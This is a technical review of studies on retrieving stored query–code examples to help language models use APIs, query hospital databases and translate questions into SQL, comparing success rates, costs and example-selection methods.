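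Useful examples may take longer to accumulate in real use than in these shuffled sequences. A random shuffle mixes the topics evenly, so a system will usually have seen all three within about the first ten requests. Real users may ask only about restaurants for a month and then start asking about shares, when the store has no relevant examples. The shuffled sequences also cover just three services, with about 100 requests each. A system that handles hundreds of APIs would take much longer to collect an example for each.

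### Trying the cheap model first

GPT-4 cost more than 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 on every set of requests, so the full system tries GPT-3.5 first. The table gives the success rates measured by people and the total cost for the 100 mixed requests. In the middle columns, people also decided which solutions to store and when to call GPT-4. In the last two columns, a GPT-4 judge made those decisions, and the cost includes its fees.

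| System | Success, people decide (%) | Cost | Success, GPT-4 decides (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 25 | $0.36 | 25 | $0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 45 | $0.48 | 47 | $2.46 |
| GPT-4 alone | 59 | $13.77 | 59 | $13.77 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 78 | $10.27 | 77 | $12.07 |
| GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 | 63 | $11.84 | 54 | $12.99 |
| GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, with retrieval | 80 | $5.90 | 72 | $5.78 |

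When people decided which requests to pass on to GPT-4, trying GPT-3.5 first cost $11.84, compared with $13.77 for GPT-4 alone. The saving was small because GPT-3.5 failed on three quarters of the requests, which GPT-4 then had to handle. Adding a shared store of past query–code pairs cut the cost to $5.90.

Much of that saving came from GPT-4's stored solutions guiding GPT-3.5, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, needs no special design. We can estimate how often this happened from the judge's published accuracy and precision. For the full system, these figures are consistent with about 145 attempts at 100 requests, which would mean that about 45 requests went on to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 solved the other 55 or so. GPT-3.5 had solved 45 with a store of only its own solutions. The ten extra successes are a rough measure of GPT-4's help, although the shared store was also larger, with 80 solutions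 by the end.

On this estimate, the number of requests that went on to GPT-4 fell from about 75 to 45. Each request also cost less, about 12 cents instead of 15, because GPT-4 had examples too. Together, these changes cut the cost of GPT-4 by slightly more than half.

In the study's main result, the full system beat GPT-4 by 10 points at less than half the cost. The margin was 21 points in the human-judged test. But GPT-4 with retrieval was only two requests behind the full system, so nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the retrieved examples, and trying GPT-3.5 first mainly saved money.

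Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama before the other two models. On the single-topic sets, with GPT-4 as judge, this full system scored 97% on places, 98% on weather and 85% on stock. It was also cheaper, at $6.70 instead of $8.10 for the stock requests, but they counted Llama as free because they ran it on their own machines. The scores are probably too high, because a request counts as solved once the judge accepts an answer from any of the three models, and each extra attempt gives a lenient judge another chance to accept a wrong one.

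Sarukkai and colleagues later used a similar arrangement with newer models, though their system calls the expensive model when the cheap one's answers disagree, not when a judge rejects them. On AppWorld, where the tasks are harder, GPT-4.1-mini completed 28% of tasks with no examples, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions as examples, and 66% when it could also hand difficult steps to Claude. This last setup cost 29% as much as using Claude throughout, which completed 83% of tasks.

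### Running without user feedback

Users may not want to report after every answer whether it succeeded. The last two columns of the table show the results when Zhang and colleagues used the GPT-4 judge instead.

Retrieval worked about as well as before, even though the judge must have let some wrong solutions into the store. With examples, GPT-3.5 scored 47% instead of 45%, and GPT-4 scored 77% instead of 78%. The full system's success rate still fell from 80% to 72%, because the judge also determined when to call GPT-4. Each time it accepted a wrong answer from GPT-3.5, the system stopped without calling GPT-4. GPT-4 calls fell from 1.25 to 0.59 per request. Without retrieval, trying GPT-3.5 first was now worse than using GPT-4 alone, at 54% against 59%.

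The judge also added about two cents per request. This is small compared with GPT-4's own cost, but it made GPT-3.5 with retrieval five times as expensive.

The full system was still faster than GPT-4 alone, taking about 40 seconds per request instead of 53. Without examples, trying both models in turn took 90 seconds. Zhang and colleagues list these delays as a limitation, along with the fixed order of models, which sends a request to GPT-3.5 first even when only GPT-4 can solve it. They also expected the system to do less well on specialist questions.

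### The missing comparison

The study's main limitation is still that it did not compare retrieved examples with fixed or random ones. When all the requests are for one service, almost any stored pair shows how to call that service and read its reply, so examples chosen without retrieval might have produced most of the gain.

Their case studies of GPT-3.5 illustrate the problem. In one, the model called Google Places with the wrong parameters, and in another, it tried to use its Google Places key for WeatherAPI. Any working program for the right service would have been a good example in both cases. In a third, the model mishandled a variable while calculating how much a share price had risen. A program that compared two prices would probably have helped more there than one that looked up a single price, so similarity to the query may have mattered.

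Qin and colleagues came closer to running the missing test. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT descriptions of each service, then added a few worked examples without searching for ones similar to the request. On weather requests, text-davinci-003's success rate rose from 39% to 99% and ChatGPT's from 92% to 99%. On stock requests, the rates rose from 34% to 63% and from 39% to 65%. These gains are similar in size to many of EcoAssistant's, but the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. The models in Qin and colleagues' test could use ready-made commands, such as one for today's weather in a given city, while EcoAssistant's had to write whole programs. Still, the stock result suggests that examples help even when a model has a description of the service, and that they can help without any search.

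Sarukkai and colleagues' tests on AppWorld give a similar hint. Even with only five solutions in the store, GPT-4.1-mini did substantially better than with no examples. Their system normally retrieves three solutions at a time for AppWorld tasks, so the search had very little to choose from.

A simple, direct test would be to give GPT-3.5 the same correct Alpha Vantage program for all 100 stock requests and compare the result with the 68% it reached with retrieval. The fixed program would have an advantage because it would be available for the first request, when EcoAssistant's store was still empty.

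## Do the gains appear in other kinds of task?

The gains do appear in other kinds of task, but their size depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. Adding retrieved examples to a prompt that had only documentation often raised success rates by 15 points or more, and once by 75. When the prompt already had a few good examples, the gains were 4 to 16 points. The tests cover house searches, spreadsheets, hospital records, database queries, household chores and arithmetic, all with models that newer ones have since replaced.

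### House searches and spreadsheets

The 75-point gain comes from *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, at the AI company SambaNova, wanted to know whether freely available models could match GPT-4 at operating software. One of their tests simulates a property website with 15 functions, 12 of which set search criteria such as the price range or the number of bedrooms. A program has to set the location, choose between buying and renting, set criteria, and then call the search function.

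Xu and colleagues wrote ten examples for retrieval and 100 test requests. No test request needed exactly the same combination of functions as an example, and three of the criteria functions appeared in no example. The model always had documentation for the functions. With retrieval, it also had the three stored examples closest in meaning to the request. The researchers ran each program the model wrote and compared the criteria it set with those in a reference program.

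They ran similar tests with other tools, in a collection they called ToolBench, which is separate from the ToolBench that EcoAssistant's requests came from. The table gives success rates in percent, first with documentation only and then with documentation plus three retrieved examples. StarCoder and CodeGen are open models that specialise in code.

| Tool | Functions | Stored examples | GPT-4 | LLaMA-30B | StarCoder | CodeGen-16B |
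|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House search | 15 | 10 | 77 → 97 | 0 → 66 | 7 → 82 | 0 → 52 |
| Trip booking | 20 | 11 | 92 → 97 | 0 → 45 | 13 → 52 | 0 → 28 |
| Google Sheets | 108 | 10 | 6 → 63 | 0 → 37 | 6 → 48 | 1 → 32 |
| Weather | 9 | 18 | 81 → 93 | 39 → 78 | 32 → 91 | 7 → 64 |
| Cat pictures | 6 | 12 | 97 → 96 | 49 → 84 | 71 → 84 | 78 → 72 |

Xu and colleagues report that the largest gain for an open model on house search is 79%. Among the models whose scores they list with and without retrieved demonstrations, StarCoder gains the most, at 75 points.

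The open models could therefore write programs that differed from every example. But the differences were probably small. To measure them, Xu and colleagues imagined turning a stored program *e* into the required program *t* at random. The process keeps or drops each call in *e* with equal probability, then fills each gap with a random choice from the tool's |*D*| functions. The chance of arriving at *t* is

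*p*(*t* | *e*) = (1/2)^|*e*| × (1/|*D*|)^|*t* \ *e*|

where |*e*| is the number of calls in the example and |*t* \ *e*| is the number of calls that *t* needs and *e* lacks. Suppose a tool has ten functions, the example has four calls and the new program needs two that the example lacks. The chance is then (1/2)⁴ × (1/10)², or 1 in 1,600. The distance between the two programs is the logarithm of 1/*p*, and a tool's overall score is the average distance from each test program to its nearest example.

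House search scored 7.3, compared with 2.2 for weather and 11.1 for trip booking. If the logarithm is to base 2, which fits the scores for the simplest tools, each missing function adds about 3.9 to the house-search score. Every house-search program also has at least three calls, which add 3. So for a typical request, the nearest example lacked only about one of the functions needed.

These experiments compare prompts that include retrieved examples with prompts that include none. Xu and colleagues did not test fixed or random examples. The retriever chose three examples for each prompt from a store of only ten, and any of the ten would have shown how to begin and end a house search. Using the same three examples in every prompt might therefore have produced most of the gain.

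The Google Sheets result is the most surprising. GPT-4 gained 57 points, much more than on the other tools, and it had gained nothing on weather in the EcoAssistant tests. To change the price of beef in a spreadsheet, for example, a program has to find the cell that contains the price as well as call the right function. But part of GPT-4's problem was the format of its answers. An instruction to write only code raised its score from 6% to 29%. Adding retrieved examples to that instruction raised it to 69%, so about 40 points of the gain came from something other than format.

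### Which mistakes do examples prevent?

Xu and colleagues sorted the models' errors on the weather tool into three types. When asked to move a robot to position (20, 30), for example, a model might choose the wrong function (one that raises the robot's arm), give the right function the wrong arguments (the coordinates reversed), or wrap the correct call in an explanation that the computer can't run. GPT-4 failed on 19 of 100 weather requests and never chose the wrong function. StarCoder failed on 68, divided almost evenly among the three types. CodeGen failed on 93, 63 of them because of wrong arguments.

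Even with no documentation, GPT-4 usually chose the right weather function, probably from memory, while the open models struggled to do so.

Xu and colleagues tested how far an example could reduce wrong arguments by picking one by hand for each test request. Each example solved the same problem with different values, like the Apple program for the Microsoft question. Success rates rose by up to 45%. They intended this as an upper limit, since no real system can have a perfect example for every request. But three retrieved examples raised StarCoder's score on the same tool by 59 points, so several good examples can apparently help more than a single ideal one. The weather store had two examples for each type of request, which made good matches easy to find.

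As with Google Sheets, a plain instruction accounted for some of the gain on the weather task. Telling StarCoder to write only code raised its score from 32% to 71%, about two thirds of the improvement from the examples. On house search, the same instruction did not help the open models, which scored 0% to 2% with it. They needed examples of how the calls fit together, because the documentation described each function separately.

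### Choosing among 50 services

A house-search program uses one service. In *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), models had to choose among 50 services, including Google Places, Wikipedia and others for weather and sports, and then write one correct call.

ChatGPT generated the examples. It read the documentation for a service, wrote a request that a user might make, and tried to fulfil it with up to four calls, reading the result of each. It then recorded whether it had succeeded and wrote another request, with a list of earlier ones in the prompt so that it would try something different. It did this 60 times per service. GPT-4 removed the invalid attempts, and Wang and colleagues set aside 15 requests per service as a test set, which they checked by hand. ChatGPT reworded the rest to make a store of about 7,000 examples.

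All the models had documentation, and retrieval added the eight stored examples nearest to the request. The researchers compared each call with a reference call, and ChatGPT judged any arguments in free text. Retrieval raised the success rate from 61% to 76% for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, from 33% to 63% for Llama-2-13B, and from 11% to 42% for the smaller Llama-2-7B. The documentation for all 50 services was too long for the two Llama models, so both with and without retrieval they had the help of a shortlist of 15 services that always included the right one.

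With retrieved examples, GPT-4 chose the reference service 93% of the time instead of 78%. A fixed prompt would be unlikely to match this gain, because eight examples can cover at most eight services, while the search can find examples for whichever service the request seems to need. Wang and colleagues did not test fixed or random examples, but random ones probably would not have worked nearly as well with so many services.

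The gain may still be larger than users would see. The test requests and the stored examples came from the same process, so they are probably more alike than real users' requests would be. Scoring may also have favoured retrieval. Wang and colleagues checked 30 of GPT-4's errors and found about a third hard to judge, partly because more than one service could sometimes answer the request. Examples from the same process could show the model which of two suitable services the answer key used. These hard-to-judge errors did fall by more than half with retrieval, from 36.7% of the original sample to 16.7%. But clear mistakes in choosing a service and in filling in its arguments also each fell by about half or more.

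### Hospital records

EHRAgent is the best test of whether the search itself helps. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without the store on 580 questions about MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The correct answers came from the reference database queries.

The EHRAgent paper does not state what was in the prompt when the store was removed. The prompt presumably contained the four handmade examples that EHRAgent starts with, since the paper describes these as the fixed set that retrieved examples replace, and every rival system received the same four. If so, this experiment compares retrieved examples with fixed ones, on far more questions than the 30 in Dannenhauer and colleagues' test.

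A question's difficulty level depends on how many tables it needs. For example, a question about how many patients had a temporary tracheostomy is level II because it needs two tables, one for admissions and one for procedures.

| Difficulty | Success with store (%) | Success without store (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I (easiest) | 71.58 | 65.96 | 5.6 |
| Level II | 66.34 | 54.46 | 11.9 |
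| Level III | 49.70 | 37.13 | 12.6 |
| Level IV (hardest) | 49.14 | 42.74 | 6.4 |
| All, as published | 58.97 | 51.73 | 7.2 |

The published total without the store, 51.73%, doesn't fit the rates above it. All the rates correspond to whole numbers of questions if the four levels have about 95, 202, 167 and 116 questions. These sizes reproduce the published total with the store, 58.97%, exactly, but they give 49.0% without it. The true gain may therefore be nearer ten points than seven.

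The gain is largest for questions of medium difficulty. GPT-4 could already answer many of the easiest questions with fixed examples. At the hardest level, the system solved fewer than half of the questions, so it had fewer relevant solutions to store. This would explain the smaller gain at that level, though Shi and colleagues did not test the explanation.

The store mainly helped the model write programs that gave the right answer. It had little effect on whether they ran. With the store, 86% of questions led to a program that ran, compared with 83% without it. In the EcoAssistant tests, by contrast, much of GPT-3.5's gain came from producing code that could run. EHRAgent's longer execution loop probably removes most crashes even without a similar example.

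Other parts of EHRAgent mattered more than the store. Success fell to 43% without the step that looks for the cause of an error, to 34% without the background notes, and to 25% when the system planned in plain language instead of code.

The result also held on eICU, a database of intensive-care patients from across the United States, where success fell from 53% to 46% without the store. Shi and colleagues also found that shuffling the questions had almost no effect on the final success rate, as Zhang and colleagues had found with EcoAssistant.

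### Arithmetic

Alazraki and Rei (2024), in *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, tested retrieved examples on word problems with large numbers, where the tools are arithmetic operations. A small trained addition to Llama 3 8B suggests several operations for each step, and the ordinary model then continues the solution given those suggestions. The system retrieves worked problems that use the suggested operations, even if they are worded quite differently from the current problem.

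Without the retrieved problems, accuracy fell from 70% to 58% on questions that needed one of 13 possible operations, and from 21% to 13% on questions that needed several. On a set with only the four basic operations, it fell from 46% to 44%. It also fell by 4 to 6 points on three sets of problems unlike those used in training. It is unclear whether fixed examples replaced the retrieved ones, so these figures could compare retrieval with fixed examples or with no examples.

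In another version of the system, the model chose from a list of lettered options instead of writing the next step. Retrieved examples brought no improvement to this version in preliminary tests, so Alazraki and Rei left them out. An example of a written solution may be of little use to a model that only has to pick a letter.

### Examples that an agent collects for itself

Sarukkai and colleagues instead measured how much an agent improves as it adds its own successes to the store. Their baseline already retrieved examples from a small store written by humans, and the improved agent searched a store that also contained its own successes. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of a larger store and does not show how much retrieval helps compared with a fixed prompt. In Wordcraft, the baseline's whole store fitted into every prompt, so the baseline was in practice a fixed prompt.

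Of the three environments, only InterCode-SQL involves code. The agent explores a database with SQL queries, then submits one as its answer, which the environment checks against a reference. ALFWorld's household chores and Wordcraft's element puzzles use short text commands. The table gives average success rates in percent over five runs with GPT-4o-mini, on tasks the agent had not seen while collecting examples.

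| Store | ALFWorld (no code) | InterCode-SQL (code) | Wordcraft (no code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Plus the agent's own successes | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Copying the best store | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Choosing the best examples | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both methods | 93 | 82 | 69 |

The code task had the smallest gain, 4 points. With 234 test tasks, that is about nine more correct answers per run.

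Sarukkai and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the first quarter of the tasks that the agent attempted while filling its store. On ALFWorld, success rose from 73% to 84% over the first 100 tasks, and reached 89% after 3,500. As a store grows, the search retrieves each new example less often. Some additions temporarily lowered the success rate.

The last three rows of the table show two ways to get a better store. In the first, five agents each build a store from the same tasks. After 10 tasks, and each time the number of tasks doubles, the system replaces the store whose agent has recently done worst with a copy of the best one. This helped a little on ALFWorld but did not help by itself in the other two environments.

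The other method scores each trajectory by what happened when agents used it as an example. Its score is

*Q*(τ) = Σ *o*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(τ) / Σ *f*ᵢ(τ)

where *f*ᵢ(τ) is the number of times the search retrieved trajectory τ during task *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the agent completed that task and 0 if it failed. Suppose the search retrieved a trajectory four times in one successful task, ten times in another and six times in a failed one. Its score is (4 + 10) / 20 = 0.7. For each training task, the system keeps only the highest-scoring solution from the five stores. A trajectory retrieved in fewer than three tasks gets an average score, since there is too little evidence to judge it.

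Some successful trajectories were better examples than others. When Sarukkai and colleagues built stores from the lowest-scoring successes instead, agents did worse on ALFWorld and Wordcraft at every store size, but on InterCode-SQL they did worse only with smaller stores. Both methods need about five times as many model calls while the stores are filling, but no extra calls afterwards.

Sarukkai and colleagues compared the gains with those from other ways of improving an agent. On ALFWorld, switching from GPT-4o-mini to the stronger GPT-4o raised the baseline from 73% to 88%. Keeping GPT-4o-mini and adding its own successes to the store raised it to 89%, and the two selection methods together raised it to 93%. They did not test GPT-4o with the larger store, so it is unknown whether the benefits would combine. The comparison also covers only household chores, where the store helped most.

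Another option is to let the baseline agent try each task more than once and count its best attempt. In all three environments, it needed two or three attempts to match a single attempt by the agent with the larger store. On InterCode-SQL, an agent with instructions written specially for the task scored 73%, or 84% when it was told which parts of the database were relevant. The agent with the best self-collected store scored 82% without that information.

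### Retrieval or fine-tuning?

Three of the studies also used their examples to fine-tune a model. The table compares success rates in percent. The figures for GPT-4o-mini are for the store built with both selection methods.

| Task | Model | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to 50 services | Llama-2-7B | 42 | 73 |
| Calls to 50 services | Mistral-7B | 48 | 77 |
| House search | LLaMA-30B | 66 | 85 |
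| Google Sheets | LLaMA-30B | 37 | 4 |
| Database queries | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 79 |
| Household chores | GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 96 |
| Element puzzles | GPT-4o-mini | 69 | 74 |

Fine-tuning worked much better for the small open models on narrow tasks with plenty of examples. After fine-tuning on calls to the 50 services, Mistral-7B slightly outscored GPT-4 with retrieved examples and no longer needed documentation in the prompt.

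After fine-tuning, LLaMA did worse on Google Sheets than it had with three retrieved examples. Xu and colleagues had trained one model on all the tools together, with 1,800 examples for house search but only 118 for spreadsheets. The fine-tuned model scored only 3% on spreadsheets even when it was also given retrieved examples and told to write only code.

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget tools it learned earlier. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model on the 50 services in four batches. The model correctly handled 81% of requests for the first batch of services after training on that batch, but only 2% after training on the second. Mixing a tenth of the old examples into the new training kept the figure at 76%, but developers have to keep the old examples and repeat some of the training each time. A store avoids this repeated training.

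In *GenTool*, He, Neville and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models only on examples that involved the tools and requests in the test. After this training, the rate at which Mistral-7B chose the right tool fell from 45% to 12%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 41% to 17%, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 29% to 16%. Only Phi-3.5 improved, from 24% to 28%. These results could look like evidence against showing a model related examples.

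But this was fine-tuning, not retrieval. He and colleagues tested GPT models only without examples, so their experiments do not show that retrieved examples harm those models.

The design of the test probably explains much of the decline. He and colleagues tested whether a model would switch to a better tool when one became available. In training, a request for the best restaurants in New York and their cuisines might come with a tool that lists only the restaurants, or with no suitable tool. In the test, the same request comes with a tool that also gives the cuisines. A model that has memorised the earlier answer will choose wrongly. Narrow training seems to have been harmful in general too, because Mistral-7B also fell to 18% after fine-tuning on the ordinary examples that He and colleagues started from.

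After training on a wide mixture of cases, including pairs with and without the better tool, Mistral-7B reached 80% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 90%. GPT-4o scored 76% without examples. The same risk could arise with retrieval if a store contains a solution that uses an old service and a better service has since appeared, but the prompt could also describe the new service.

### Which results can be compared?

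The table brings together the main results for retrieved examples. The figures for hospital records are the published totals.

| Domain | Model | Comparison | Baseline | Success (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House search | GPT-4 | Example against none | Documentation | 77 → 97 | 20 |
| House search | StarCoder | Example against none | Documentation | 7 → 82 | 75 |
| Google Sheets | GPT-4 | Example against none | Documentation | 6 → 63 | 57 |
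| Calls to 50 services | GPT-4 | Example against none | Documentation | 61 → 76 | 16 |
| Calls to 50 services | Llama-2-13B | Example against none | Documentation | 33 → 63 | 30 |
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | Retrieved against fixed (presumably) | Four handmade examples | 52 → 59 | 7 |
| Hospital records, eICU | GPT-4 | Retrieved against fixed (presumably) | Four handmade examples | 46 → 53 | 7 |
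| Arithmetic, six sets | Llama 3 8B | Unclear | System without retrieved examples | 13–71 → 21–77 | 2 to 12 |
| Database queries | GPT-4o-mini | Larger store against smaller | Search of 10 human examples | 75 → 79 | 4 |
| Household chores (no code) | GPT-4o-mini | Larger store against smaller | Search of 18 human examples | 73 → 89 | 16 |
| Element puzzles (no code) | GPT-4o-mini | Larger store against smaller | A few human examples | 55 → 64 | 9 |

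The house-search and Google Sheets rows are directly comparable because Xu and colleagues used the same prompts and number of examples for both. The two hospital rows are also comparable with each other, as are the three GPT-4o-mini rows. GPT-4's gains of 20 points on house search and 16 on the 50 services can be roughly compared, since both baselines had documentation and no examples, but one score depends on a whole program and the other on a single call.

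The hospital baseline probably had four carefully chosen examples, so it already had much of the benefit that the house-search figures include. The table therefore does not show that retrieval is less useful for hospital records than for house searches. None of these studies compared similar examples with random ones from the same store.

The hospital results are the strongest evidence here that retrieving examples can beat a good fixed prompt when a model writes whole programs. But the questions were based on templates, which probably made close matches unusually common.

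## What makes a stored example similar enough to help?

A stored example helps most when its code has the structure the new request needs. Choosing examples by similar wording is less reliable, and in some tests it worked hardly better than choosing at random. The best evidence comes from work on translating questions into SQL, the standard database query language, because researchers have measured similar wording and similar code separately.

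### The task and how researchers score it

The model receives a question in English and the database's schema, a list of its tables and columns. It has to write a query, which here means the database code rather than the user's question. Most studies report execution accuracy. They run the model's query and a reference query on the same database, and count the model's query as correct if the outputs match. A query can therefore be written differently from the reference and still be correct, but one that returns the right rows with an extra column usually fails.

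Many of the studies use Spider, a 2018 collection of about 10,000 questions on 200 databases. Researchers take their examples from its training questions and test on 1,034 others, which use different databases. A stored query therefore almost never contains the table and column names that the new one needs, and can supply little more than the form of a query. A stored Alpha Vantage program, by contrast, already has the right operation and parameter names.

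Here are three questions with their queries. The wording of the France question is illustrative.

```
How many singers are from France?
SELECT count(*) FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'

How many singers are from each country?
SELECT country, count(*) FROM singer GROUP BY country

How many heads of the departments are older than 56?
SELECT count(*) FROM head WHERE age > 56
```

The two questions about singers are almost the same, but they need different queries. The France query filters the table and returns one number, while the per-country query groups the singers by country and returns a number for each. The question about department heads has a different subject from the France question, but both queries count the rows that meet one condition. A model could turn one query into the other by changing the names, the value and the comparison sign.

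Mai, Tal and Mohamed (2024), in *Learning Metadata-Agnostic Representations for Text-to-SQL In-Context Example Selection*, put numbers on such differences. Their query edit distance counts the SQL keywords to insert or remove to turn one query into another, and ignores table and column names. Keywords fall into groups, such as comparisons (=, >, <), and each group *k* has a weight *w*ₖ. If a change inserts *I*ₖ keywords from a group and removes *R*ₖ, then

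distance = Σ (*w*ₖ |*I*ₖ − *R*ₖ| + 0.2 × min(*I*ₖ, *R*ₖ))

A swap within a group adds only 0.2 to the distance, so the France query is 0.2 away from the department-heads query. To turn the France query into the one for each country, we remove WHERE (0.5) and = (0.3) and add GROUP BY (0.6), for a total of 1.4. Larger changes add more, such as joining a second table (3) or nesting one query inside another (4).

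### Five ways to choose examples

*Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes four existing ways to pick examples from a store and introduces a fifth, DAIL-SQL.

- Random selection takes any *k* examples.
- Question similarity takes the examples whose questions have the nearest embeddings, much as EcoAssistant does.
- Masked question similarity does the same after blanking out table names, column names and values. The France question becomes "How many [MASK] are from [MASK]?"
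- Query similarity has a model write a draft SQL query, then looks for stored queries with similar keywords, while keeping some variety among them.
- DAIL-SQL ranks the examples by masked question similarity, but gives priority to those whose queries are similar enough to a draft.

Masking brings the department-heads question closer to the France question, since both now ask how many of something meet a condition. It does little to separate the two questions about singers, which still differ only by the word "each". A draft query can separate them, because a draft for the question about each country will probably contain GROUP BY. DAIL-SQL can then skip the stored France query and select one that counts the students in each major, for example. The draft can be useful even with the wrong column names, as long as its structure is about right.

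Gao and colleagues also tested an "upper limit" version of DAIL-SQL, which chooses examples using the reference query instead of the draft. The prompt doesn't include the reference query, but the chosen examples give clues to its structure. No real system could work this way, because it wouldn't have the reference query.

The table gives their execution accuracy in percent with one, three and five examples. All four models are long out of date. The similarity column gives the keyword overlap between the chosen queries and the reference query, for five examples. This is the number of keywords they share divided by the number that appear in either.

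| Selection | Query similarity | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | – | 72.3 | 74.4 | 71.7 | 43.7 |
| Random | 0.48 | 77.4, 79.4, 79.5 | 73.9, 73.6, 75.7 | 70.6, 71.6, 72.1 | 47.9, 46.9, – |
| Question similarity | 0.61 | 78.8, 79.2, 79.9 | 74.3, 74.7, 75.1 | 72.3, 74.1, 73.2 | 48.5, 47.1, – |
| Masked question similarity | 0.77 | 79.1, 81.5, 82.0 | 76.0, 77.3, 77.9 | 75.0, 77.0, 78.6 | 48.7, 52.3, – |
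| DAIL-SQL | 0.94 | 80.2, 81.7, 82.4 | 75.5, 77.8, 78.1 | 76.9, 79.5, 80.5 | 49.2, 53.6, – |
| Upper limit | 0.97 | 81.0, 83.4, 84.4 | 77.2, 79.2, 79.6 | 77.5, 81.1, 82.4 | 49.4, 54.4, – |

Unlike the EcoAssistant study, this comparison includes random examples. For GPT-4, five random examples added 7.2 points and five chosen by DAIL-SQL added 10.1, so about 70% of the benefit came from having any examples. Choosing examples by ordinary question similarity instead of at random added 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 1,034. Masking the questions before comparing them added another 2.1 points.

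The older text-davinci-003 shows the opposite pattern. Five random examples raised its score by 0.4 points and DAIL-SQL's raised it by 8.8, so nearly all of its gain came from how the examples were selected. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with one or three random examples than with none. Perhaps GPT-4 could pick up the task's conventions from any example, while text-davinci-003 needed a query it could copy more directly.

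The draft query contributed less than the masking. With GPT-4, DAIL-SQL scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than masked question similarity, but with GPT-3.5 it scored half a point lower in one case. *Solid-SQL* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also gained little from a draft. It finds examples by masked question, writes a first query, then searches again for stored queries with a similar parse tree, a diagram of how the parts of a query fit together. The second round raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on Spider from 81.5% to 82.1%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 80.4% to 79.9%.

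One reason may be that a draft is most likely to have the wrong structure when the question is hard, which is when the draft matters most. The search then finds examples with the same wrong structure. The upper limit's examples were only slightly closer to the reference query than DAIL-SQL's (0.97 against 0.94), but GPT-4 scored 2 points higher with them. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the drafts.

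They also tested how much of each example to show. In the table, every example included its database's schema. When they kept only the question and its query, the examples were much shorter and GPT-4's best score rose to 83.5%. GPT-4 did worse when they also left out the question, so it was using the link between question and query. The weaker text-davinci-003 and Vicuna did better with the full schemas.

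Examples no longer helped LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, five examples raised its score from 13% to as much as 31%. After fine-tuning on Spider's training questions, it scored 67% without examples and 61% to 62% with five. Gao and colleagues suspected that the model had adapted too closely to prompts without examples.

### Training a search to ignore the subject

Masking requires a program or a model to find the right words to blank out. Mai and colleagues, at Amazon, instead trained an embedding network to ignore a question's subject matter. Their system, MARLO, learns to give a question and a query similar embeddings when the query is a short edit distance from the one paired with that question. They favoured misleading training pairs, in which the questions had similar wording but different queries, or different wording but similar queries.

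Close wording only slightly improved the odds that two questions had similar queries. Of about 1.1 million pairs of questions with close wording, 15% had queries at a distance below 1, and 71% had queries at a distance of 3 or more. Among the roughly 48 million pairs with more distant wording, the shares were 11% and 68%. These counts are rough, since the paper also gives a much lower overall share of similar queries, about 1%.

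One test question was "What are the different conference names?", which needs a plain list without duplicates. Ordinary question similarity retrieved a question about the primary conference of the school with the lowest score in a competition. The query for that question joins two tables, sorts the result and keeps one row. MARLO retrieved "What are the different film Directors?", whose query is identical to the one needed apart from the names.

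The next table gives the median edit distance between the chosen queries and the correct one, and the execution accuracy in percent with eight examples. The accuracy measure is a lenient version that ignores extra columns and column order. "Skills" means that a model first describes the skills each question requires, and the search compares those descriptions.

| Selection | Median distance | Claude 2.1 | Mistral Large | Llama 3 70B |
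|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | – | 78.5 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Random | 53.4 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Question similarity | 50.7 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| Masked question similarity | 46.0 | 80.3 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| Skills | 38.2 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| MARLO | 0.2 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 83.0 |

The distances seem inconsistent with the formula, which gives 3 for an added join. In the paper's examples, however, a query with a join that the correct query lacks scores 100. A median near 50 therefore probably means that about half of the chosen queries differed from the correct one in a major way. If so, searching by wording made major mismatches only slightly rarer than choosing at random did.

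MARLO's 0.2 mostly shows that the training worked, because the network learned from this same distance. Accuracy is the fairer test, and it improved much less. MARLO beat random selection by 4.2 points with Claude 2.1, 1.8 with Mistral Large and 1.2 with Llama 3. With Llama 3, ordinary question similarity did just as well as MARLO. The advantage was larger on difficult questions, where MARLO beat the other methods by 4 to 7 points with Claude and Mistral.

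Examples look more valuable on the usual, stricter measure, where MARLO's raised Claude 2.1 from 67.5% to 80.8%. That is a gain of 13.3 points, compared with 5.1 on the lenient measure, so more than half of it came from returning the expected columns in the expected order. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they compared the keywords of GPT-4's queries with those of the reference queries. Without examples, 22% matched, compared with 52% with five random examples and 72% with DAIL-SQL's. The examples seem to have taught GPT-4 how the people who built Spider write SQL, even where its own queries already worked. Matching their style matters to a user only if other software expects the output in a particular form.

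### Is closer always better?

*SAFE-SQL* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy at different degrees of similarity. Its examples are generated for each test question rather than retrieved from a store. GPT-4o writes ten similar questions with queries and step-by-step reasoning, scores them from 0 to 10, and keeps those that score at least 8. It then answers the test question with those examples in the prompt.

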